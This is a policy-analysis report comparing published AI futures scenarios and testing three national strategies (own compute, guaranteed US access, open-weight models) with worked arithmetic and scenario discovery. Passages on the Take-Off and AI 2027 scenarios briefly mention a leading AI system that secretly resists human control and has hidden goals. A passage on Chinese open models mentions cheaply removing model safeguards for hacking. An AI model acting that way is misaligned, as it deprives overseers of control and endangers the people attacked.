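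The WTO's model comes closer to representing ownership than the work of the OECD and Harvard economists does. It has a sector that sells AI services across borders, so a country without AI companies can import what it needs. In a fourth scenario, which Bacchetta and colleagues leave out of their article for simplicity, countries that are worse at producing these services partly catch up with those that are better. Both features concern where AI services are produced rather than who owns the producers. A data centre in Kenya, for example, adds to Kenyan output even if all its shareholders live in California.

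The WTO also estimates that the return on capital will rise by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, because AI services replace workers and need a lot of capital. Wages still rise for all groups of workers. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the simulations, adds that the size of such shifts depends on how fast AI grows in the long run and how far capital and labour complement each other. The estimate is a reason to care who owns the capital, but it doesn't show which countries the owners live in.

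The WTO exists to promote open trade, and its report concludes that open trade helps AI to spread. The report also acknowledges comments on early drafts from people at Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Semiconductor Industry Association, as well as from many academics and officials. This background does not discredit the simulations, but it is relevant where the report presents access to imported AI mainly as an opportunity and says less about dependence on the companies that sell it.

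### PwC's three versions of 2035

PwC's *Value in motion* also uses adoption, but its three scenarios differ most in how much a firm gains after adopting AI. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, developed the scenarios' stories in workshops and then gave each one its own numbers.

| | Trust-Based Transformation | Tense Transition | Turbulent Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from adopting AI | 33% | 17% | 1% |
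| New human tasks for every ten that AI takes over | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| How companies use AI | Mostly responsibly | Typically | Mostly recklessly |
| Global warming path | 1.5°C | Mixed, by region | 2.5°C |

In the best scenario in PwC's *Three tomorrows*, the world economy reaches $144 trillion in 2035 instead of $132 trillion. PwC calls this an expansion of 11%, though the two figures imply 9%. In the Tense Transition scenario, output is 5% above business as usual. For the best scenario, PwC's *Turn insight into action* puts the rise in real earnings at 13–15% in Asia-Pacific and Western Europe, where firms adopt AI quickly, and at 6–10% in Africa and Latin America.

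PwC holds population, underlying economic growth and physical damage from climate change the same in all three scenarios. It took its damage estimate, 6.8% of world GDP, from a paper that *Nature* later retracted. PwC points out that revising the estimate wouldn't change the relative size of the scenarios, because the same adjustment would apply to each.

Nearly everything else changes together across the scenarios. For example, warming is limited to 1.5°C in the world that uses AI responsibly but not in the one that uses it recklessly. To estimate the value of responsible AI alone, a company would have to rerun the model with the climate path held constant.

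PwC mentions "democratisation" when explaining why AI is so beneficial in Trust-Based Transformation, but none of its parameters measures how many AI suppliers there are or who controls them. The figures for tasks come closest, because income moves from workers to the owners of capital when AI takes over more tasks than it creates. This happens only in Turbulent Times. PwC therefore represents a division between labour and capital, but not one between the owners of AI and everyone else. Its adoption model simulates companies that don't interact, so it doesn't represent competition directly, and no company in it can raise the price of an AI model that the others have come to depend on.

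PwC has a commercial interest in this choice of factors because it sells companies help with AI. Trade magazin's *PwC Value in Motion* describes the scenarios together with PwC's product for building AI agents, which supposedly lets businesses deploy agents up to ten times faster. PwC can help a client become more responsible, but the client can do little about the number of companies that build leading models. PwC assumed that about two thirds of companies would be fully responsible in the best scenario and that about two thirds would do only the legal minimum in the worst. It based these shares on discussions with its own specialists in responsible AI and AI strategy. The shares may be good guesses, but these specialists work in the business that benefits if clients believe them.

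### The British case in which faster adoption brings less growth

The Government Office for Science compares the pace of AI adoption with that of almost the same technologies as the OECD and Harvard economists do. The table of economic assumptions in the evidence annex to its 2026 scenarios gives the pace of adoption, the rough share of firms adopting AI and the effect on British growth in each scenario.

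| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Firms | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion have successfully integrated AI | Modest uplift |
| Open Frontier | The internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority have integrated it into their work | Considerable uplift |
| Augmented Growth | Smartphones in the 2010s | Around half have adopted it | Boom |
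| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | The majority use it | Reduced |
| Take-Off | Unprecedented | Most use it | Rapid, with gains concentrated at the top |

The column on firms doesn't use the same measure in every row. About a quarter of British firms already use AI in 2026, so the small proportion in Slow Burn must refer to something deeper than use. If the other rows do refer to use, the logistic formula gives a rough idea of how fast it would spread. With a ceiling of 100%, going from a quarter of firms in 2026 to half in 2030 requires a steepness of about 0.27 a year. Reaching three quarters, one reading of "majority", requires about 0.55. The Office gives no such figures, so a department that wants to monitor adoption against the table has to choose its own measure first.

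Growth rises with adoption in the first three rows and then falls in Transformation Economy. An OECD-type adoption model would instead give Transformation Economy a larger gain than Augmented Growth, because AI is equally capable in both scenarios and more firms use it in Transformation Economy.

The Office gives two reasons for the fall. The first is that unemployment and lower wages reduce what people spend, which alone cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise bring. The second is that profits flow to foreign AI companies. The Office doesn't quantify either effect, but its wording suggests that lost spending matters more. The scenario therefore clearly shows how foreign ownership would cause harm, but it is weak evidence of how much.

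Suppose two British office workers earn £40,000 each, and their employer replaces both with an American AI service that costs £12,000 per job, saving £56,000 a year. As in the Office's scenario, only half of the displaced workers find another job, which here pays £30,000. The employer's saving and the new wage add up to £86,000 of British income, compared with £80,000 before, while £24,000 a year goes to the United States. If British residents owned the AI company and its running costs were negligible, the British total would be £110,000. The national gain would therefore be £30,000 instead of £6,000, with the same level of adoption. If the American company raised its price to £15,000 per job, the British gain would disappear, although the employer would still save money by keeping the service.

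The same reasoning shows how much of the gain would have to flow abroad to cancel the benefit of faster adoption. In the estimates by Filippucci and colleagues, adopting AI at the speed of mobile phones instead of electricity raises the average gain from 0.6 to 1.5 times its central value. A country that adopted at the faster speed but paid 60% of its gain to foreign suppliers would be no better off than one that adopted at the slower speed and kept all of its gain. A 60% share seems very high if several AI companies compete on price, but it is less far-fetched if there are two companies and customers can't easily leave, as in Transformation Economy.

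GDP can leave out part of this outflow. When a British firm buys AI that runs on servers in Virginia, the payment is an import and reduces British GDP. If it buys the same service from an American-owned data centre in Wales, the profit counts towards British GDP even though it ends up abroad. Only a measure of national income, which subtracts profits paid to foreign owners, would show the loss. PwC and the WTO give their headline results as GDP.

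Take-Off complicates the British argument. Job losses are even greater than in Transformation Economy, yet the economy grows rapidly because wealthy owners spend more and investors build AI infrastructure in Britain. That fits the idea that it matters where the owners of capital live and spend their money. But AI is also much more capable in Take-Off, and an American partnership still owns the leading systems. The Government Office for Science doesn't explain why so much more of the profit would stay in Britain than in Transformation Economy.

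In Transformation Economy, the problem would get worse in the 2030s if Britain didn't build up its own strengths in AI. The country would import AI services and export lower-value labour, and even its most productive industries would send profits abroad. Tax revenue from wages would fall while spending on benefits rose. A Treasury official with only adoption scenarios would conclude that Britain had done everything right, because most of its firms were using very capable AI ahead of schedule.

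## One policy choice tested against every set

A ministry that has read all these scenarios still has to decide what to spend money on. Take a middle power, such as Britain, Canada or South Korea, with a fixed budget for the next five years and three options:

- **Option A** is to build its own computing capacity, with data centres on its own territory and under its own law.
- **Option B** is to buy guaranteed access to the leading American systems, through long contracts or an agreement with Washington.
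- **Option C** is to rely on open-weight models and spend the rest on defence against people who misuse such models.

A real government would probably mix these options, which overlap. A country that chooses A without B will mostly run open-weight models in its data centres. Attackers can download open models whichever option a country picks, so some of C's defence spending is worthwhile under A and B too.

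None of the publishers ranked these options, so the rankings below are this report's judgements, drawn from the narratives. They mostly reflect whether a country could get good AI when it needed it. A treasury that cared more about where the profits go would sometimes rank the options differently.

### Sets that leave the reader's policy out

The five UK scenarios of 2026 don't all favour the same option. In Slow Burn, option C comes first because suppliers compete on price, open models have nearly caught up and defences mostly hold. Option A comes last because, according to the Government Office for Science, computing power doesn't constrain adoption there. C leads by more in Open Frontier, where most applications don't need proprietary systems and attackers have the advantage, although many of the models are Chinese.

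A comes first narrowly in Augmented Growth, where demand for AI has outrun data centres and electricity grids, and Britain stays close to the technological frontier only if it keeps investing in infrastructure, skills and research. B comes first in Transformation Economy, because open models trail by about 18 months and a national data centre without an American contract would have to run them. The Government Office for Science adds that access to the best systems sometimes depends on geopolitical alignment, and that trade imbalances leave Britain with little leverage. A guarantee signed in 2027 would probably have better terms than one sought in 2030.

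Take-Off is the hardest to judge. A guarantee could give a Five Eyes country access months earlier, but the American partnership that gave the guarantee could also withdraw it. The leading system also secretly resists human control, so B would give the country earlier access to a dangerous system. In the outlook to 2040, a nation's prosperity depends on its place in a "global hierarchy of compute and capital ownership". This favours A, though export restrictions on chips might make A impossible.

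The first choices are thus C, C, A, B, A. Diffusion explains only part of this pattern. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ mainly because computing power is scarce in one and cheap in the other. The open-weight lag still matters in Transformation Economy, where C would probably beat B if the lag were three months, but the set has no version of that future with a shorter lag.

In the first UK edition, the ranking follows the access score, with C first in the two open futures and B first in the three closed ones. But the open futures are also the unsafe ones, and danger makes C's defence spending more valuable, so a reader can't tell whether access or danger changed the ranking.

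C comes first in both Plateau endings from the Centre for Future Generations, but for different reasons. In A Bright Winter, open models are cheap and good enough. In Decentralised Mayhem, European governments at first see open models as a lifeline, because public services can use them without exposing sensitive data. Then hackers get uncensored copies. OmniAI has warned everyone to improve their cyber defences, but few have, so a government that had chosen C would be unusually well prepared.

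The ranking changes more clearly in the website version of Big AI. C comes first in The Agent Economy, where customers can switch to slightly inferior open agents. A comes first in Silicon Blackmail, where American companies suspend services in Europe and no open model can match theirs. The endings differ mainly in how far an American restriction reaches, which is a difference in diffusion. A new European data centre also contributes to the better outcome.

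Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds give the clearest result. Among the worlds with superintelligence and a racing China, B ranks first where AI is hard to copy, because neither local chips nor open models would reproduce the leader's systems. C ranks first where AI is easy to copy, because capable models soon reach many people, including attackers. However, Washington might refuse to sell any guarantee if it had merged its laboratories into a national project, and a Chinese developer could catch up but keep its weights private, which would not help C.

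### Sets built around a recommendation or a forecast

Anthropic's two scenarios are useful to the Canadian government, which has to treat American policy as given, but they can't test that policy itself. In the scenario where the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, B comes first because every leading developer is American and Washington wants partners. In the scenario where China trails by only a few months, C probably overtakes B, because China's cheap models run on customers' own premises and Chinese military hackers have broken into critical infrastructure in most countries.

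However, the scenarios describe how far China lags, but C depends on how far open models lag. Anthropic itself reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If they continue, China could be close behind while open models fall further behind, and C would lose even in the second scenario.

*Europe 2031* has a more basic problem as a test of A. In the epilogue's alternative, Europe has 15% of the world's computing power because it chose to build, so the figure that varies is the policy being tested. In the main story, A ranks first by 2031, mostly because Washington rations access and bans frontier open models. Yet in 2027 ransomware hits organisations that had switched to weaker European AI hardest, which should worry anyone planning to build a national alternative to American systems.

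A single country would also have much less leverage than Europe as a whole. The Arq Foundation expects France to have 37% of Europe's 21 GW in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. With 370 GW worldwide, their shares are

France: 0.37 × 21 / 370 ≈ 2.1%

Norway or Germany: 0.09 × 21 / 370 ≈ 0.5%

It is hard to believe that half a per cent would deter a foreign government from cutting off access.

*AI 2027* gives almost no reason to prefer one option over another. Option B ranks first by a small margin in both endings because Five Eyes allies get limited access by August 2027. The adoption scenarios from economists and consultants give even less reason, because in them no country loses access to AI and nobody uses it for an attack.

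The table sets these judgements against the four conditions for a decision-relevant contrast.

| Set | Option that comes first | Diffusion differs | Separable from other factors | Ranking changes | Observable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, first edition | C in open futures, B in closed ones | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly, as scores have no units |
| UK scenarios, 2026 | C, C, A, B, A | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, through lags and release delays |
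| Centre for Future Generations (Plateau and Big AI) | C in three endings, A in Silicon Blackmail | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, through laws on open models |
| Sullivan and Feldman | B if AI is hard to copy, C if easy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some delay |
| Anthropic | B with a long US lead, C with a short one | Yes | No | Probably | Yes, as a lead in months |
| *Europe 2031* | A | Yes | No | No | Yes, but too late to start building |
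| *AI 2027* | B, barely | Not before the split | No | No | No contrast to observe |
| Adoption scenarios | None | Only in adoption | Partly | No | Yes, through surveys |

Some of these entries would change for a government that refuses to run Chinese models and has to accept the longer lag of Amazon's Ergo. Such a government might stay with B in Anthropic's second scenario.

### What the publishers asked governments to do

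The publishers give different advice, partly because they are advising different governments. Anthropic asks Washington to tighten chip controls, deter the copying of American models and promote American AI abroad. The *Europe 2031* group asks European governments to build far more capacity and to sign partnerships that guarantee access under European jurisdiction, which combines A and B. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to C, describing open-weight models as a check on the concentration of power but saying they need strong defences against misuse. The Government Office for Science recommends none of the options, but offers departments a method for working backwards from a future they want.

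For a country choosing B, Anthropic's advice conflicts with that of *Europe 2031*. Both would have Europe use more American technology. But Anthropic wants to lock in American infrastructure abroad, which would secure the seller's market but is the main risk of the contract for the buyer. *Europe 2031* calls for Europe to have enough leverage that nobody can exploit its dependence.

The AI Futures Project made no comparable request in *AI 2027*. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls that story a descriptive forecast and promises a successor about what the US government should do, with a "policy playbook". *AI 2040: Plan A* appears to be that successor. While writing it, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. The team then noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so earlier in the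 story it added an emergency programme to develop it. The AI Futures Project says this changed its policy priorities, which makes it a well-documented case of a scenario changing its own writers' minds.

There is little evidence that governments based decisions on these sets. The health department used the UK scenarios, but its published account doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. The House of Representatives passed its bill on remote access to chips four months before Anthropic published its scenarios. In November 2026, two House committee chairmen recommended penalties for extracting the capabilities of American models, much as Anthropic had. But their committees had started investigating in April, before the scenarios came out, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says they consulted frontier AI developers directly. The similar recommendations may show only that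 AI companies have influence in Congress.

### Can the proposal survive a story?

The AI Futures Project also proposes that anyone who recommends a policy test it by writing a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everybody is following their incentives. The project lists weaknesses that this test typically exposes, and several apply to the three options.

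It calls a proposal an "applause light" if it mainly appeals to values that nobody opposes. "Guaranteed access" risks being one until somebody says who would enforce it. Washington would have the strongest reason to break the guarantee once AI became decisive for military power, which is also when the buyer would need access most. A government that chooses A still has to answer "then what?", because owning chips doesn't settle which model will run on them. C relies on the optimistic assumption that companies will keep paying to train models and then give them away.

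A proposal can also miss the important part of the problem. The essay's example is a law making AI developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, such a law might have prevented some risky releases, but it wouldn't help OpenBrain decide whether to shut down Agent-4 with China two months behind. The same is true of A, B and C. The AI Futures Project accepts that modest policies needn't solve everything, but suggests asking how likely a scenario where the policy matters is, and how much the author had to distort the future they expect in order to write it.

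A policy that passes this test isn't necessarily good. The essay compares the written scenario to a builder's blueprint: a client should require one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. The essay also warns that people overestimate the likelihood of a future they have described in detail.

A larger difficulty is that a policy's author can choose the scenario it is tested against. Policy A looks best in *Europe 2031* and policy B looks best in Anthropic's first scenario, so supporters of either can cite a respectable scenario. The test can expose a vague proposal, but a government choosing among three clear ones would have to test them all against the same scenarios.

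### Scenario discovery: looking for the failures first

Scenario discovery takes some of that choice away from the author. Instead of writing a few futures, analysts simulate many, record where a policy fails, and define the scenarios by the conditions those failures share. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes software for doing this, and Bryant and Robert Lempert published a fuller account of the method in 2010. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) likewise defines these scenarios as sets of future states in which proposed policies miss their goals.

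RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as one step in a cycle. Decision-makers first agree on the structure of the decision. Analysts then generate cases and search them for the policy's weaknesses. The decision-makers weigh the trade-offs and may go back and design a better option.

Analysts usually describe the failures with a "box", a range for each of a few inputs. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, gives three ways to judge one:

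- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- **Density** is the share of cases inside the box that are failures.
- **Interpretability** depends on how many inputs the box restricts, with fewer being easier to understand.

Improving one of these measures tends to worsen the other. A box containing every case has full coverage but is useless as a warning, while a very small box may contain only failures but leave most failures out.

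A small invented example shows how this would work for the choice between B and C. Suppose the budget buys 100/p units of work from leading American systems, where p is their price relative to today. Under C, the country can run 50 units of open-weight AI for each percentage point of the world's computing power that it has, and a model loses half its usefulness for every 12 months it trails:

value of B = 100 / p

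value of C = 50 × s × 2^(−L/12)

Here s is the country's compute share in per cent and L is the open-weight lag in months. C fails whenever B is worth more. Four lags (3, 6, 12 and 18 months), three shares (1%, 2% and 3%) and three prices (1, 1.5 and 3) give 36 futures, and C fails in 19 of them.

A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with a box around all the cases and repeatedly peels a slice off one edge to raise the density. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains that a setting controls what percentage of the cases each peel removes, and that small slices are generally better. Here each peel removes one value of one input. The first peel removes the highest price because that raises density most, and the second removes the highest compute share. For the third peel, removing either the 2% share or the price of 1.5 gives equal results, and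 the table shows the 2% share removed.

| Box | Cases | Failures of C | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 36 | 19 | 53% | 100% |
| Price at most 1.5 | 24 | 17 | 71% | 89% |
| Also compute share at most 2% | 16 | 14 | 88% | 74% |
| Compute share at most 1% instead of 2% | 8 | 8 | 100% | 42% |

None of these boxes restricts the lag. A box defined only by a lag of at least 12 months would have a density of 72% and a coverage of 68%. A box defined only by price has almost the same density and covers far more of the failures. With these numbers, a ministry that watched only the open-weight lag would overlook the low price of American systems, which is the main reason C fails.

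The result depends on the invented formula and on which futures the analyst includes. Including more cases with lags above a year would make the lag look more important. A serious model would need thousands of cases and would have to account for damage from attacks and the chance that Washington breaks its promise. That chance is easy to add if the ministry cares only about average value, because a guarantee that fails a third of the time then has the same effect on B as a 50% higher price.

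*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* reports that classification trees, an alternative to PRIM that splits the cases step by step, often achieve better coverage and density, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis. No algorithm can find a danger that the analysts left out of the model. For example, analysts could not learn from these two formulas that the American system on sale had hidden goals, as it does in Take-Off, so they still need written stories to identify such dangers.

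### Signposts and the House report on Chinese models

Signposts are observable signs of which future is arriving. The most useful ones for choosing between B and C are the price, quality and terms of open models. Much of the recent evidence on these comes from the House committees' report of 20 November 2026. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees also considered whether American strategy leaves firms to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A middle power deciding between B and C faces much the same choice.

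| Sign | Recent evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of open models | A Chinese open model matched Mythos Preview at building attacks about five months after its release | Defence is worth more under every option |
| Licence terms | Some large commercial users must now negotiate separate agreements | C may become more expensive |
| Limits on release | Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models | C may fall behind |
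| Copies and adaptations | More than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026 | C already has many users |

The hacking evidence is less of a break with the past than the chairmen imply. The House Homeland Security Committee says the assumption that Chinese models stay six months behind "no longer holds" in cybersecurity, but its own example, a model from the company Zhipu, implies a lag of about five months. The stronger point is that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A country that bought American AI for its ministries would still be exposed to attacks like that.

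The number of derived models comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Derived models are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because an adaptation may have one user or a million. The count is also weak evidence of whether Alibaba will publish its next model.

Actual use is harder to observe. In May, Anthropic wrote that businesses used Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. Six months later, the House Homeland Security Committee found Chinese models widely used across the American economy. Both could be true, but nobody can be sure, because a company can download a model, rename it and put it inside another product. The committee's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which would list the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open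 weight AI draws rebuke*). A middle power could require one under any of the options, which would give it a much better signpost than download counts.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about hidden costs, and the chairmen also worry that ordinary tests may miss flaws in the models. But nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely, so on this point C creates less dependence than B. Users of an open model depend on its developer mainly for the next version.

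The report could also affect B. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to work with allies on lasting rules. If Washington made similar bans a condition of access to American systems, a country couldn't combine B with a version of C based on Chinese models. Such a condition is speculative, but it would resemble the link between access and alignment in Transformation Economy.

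Signposts are less helpful for A, because data centres take so long to build. Before the signs are clear, a government can secure planning permission and grid connections without yet buying chips. The Arq Foundation notes that some former industrial areas in countries such as Germany and Poland already have connections large enough for gigawatt-scale data centres. Reserving a few of those sites would keep A open at a small fraction of its full cost.

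### The objection that scenarios aren't for ranking

Many scenario writers would say that this exercise misuses scenarios, which are supposed to widen thinking. The Government Office for Science writes that scenarios expose blind spots and challenge assumptions, and that readers must suspend some disbelief to get value from them. An official who wants to know only whether A beats B may skip the details that would have changed the question. The AI Futures Project distinguishes scenario planning, which explores possibilities, from its own test, which is meant to strengthen one plan.

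This is partly right. Take-Off's most valuable lesson for a buyer may be that the best system on the market could be untrustworthy, and a ministry could learn this without ranking anything. A set can also help when the ranking never changes. If C came first in every future across a wide range of lags and prices, the government could choose C without further argument. The unchanged ranking in *AI 2027* is uninformative only because the story never varies the lag before its endings split.

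But the publishers promise that scenarios will help compare policies as well as widen thinking. The Government Office for Science tells departments to test policies against all five scenarios and identify the robust ones, which involves comparing how options perform. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a forum post on methods, describes evaluating strategies across several futures as the common feature of scenario planning. It adds that a strategy will probably work in only some of those futures, so planners must decide which are more likely. Because the budget is fixed, they can't avoid this ranking. If the scenarios don't show which differences between the futures matter, officials will still have to choose, and they will probably rely on the story they found most vivid.
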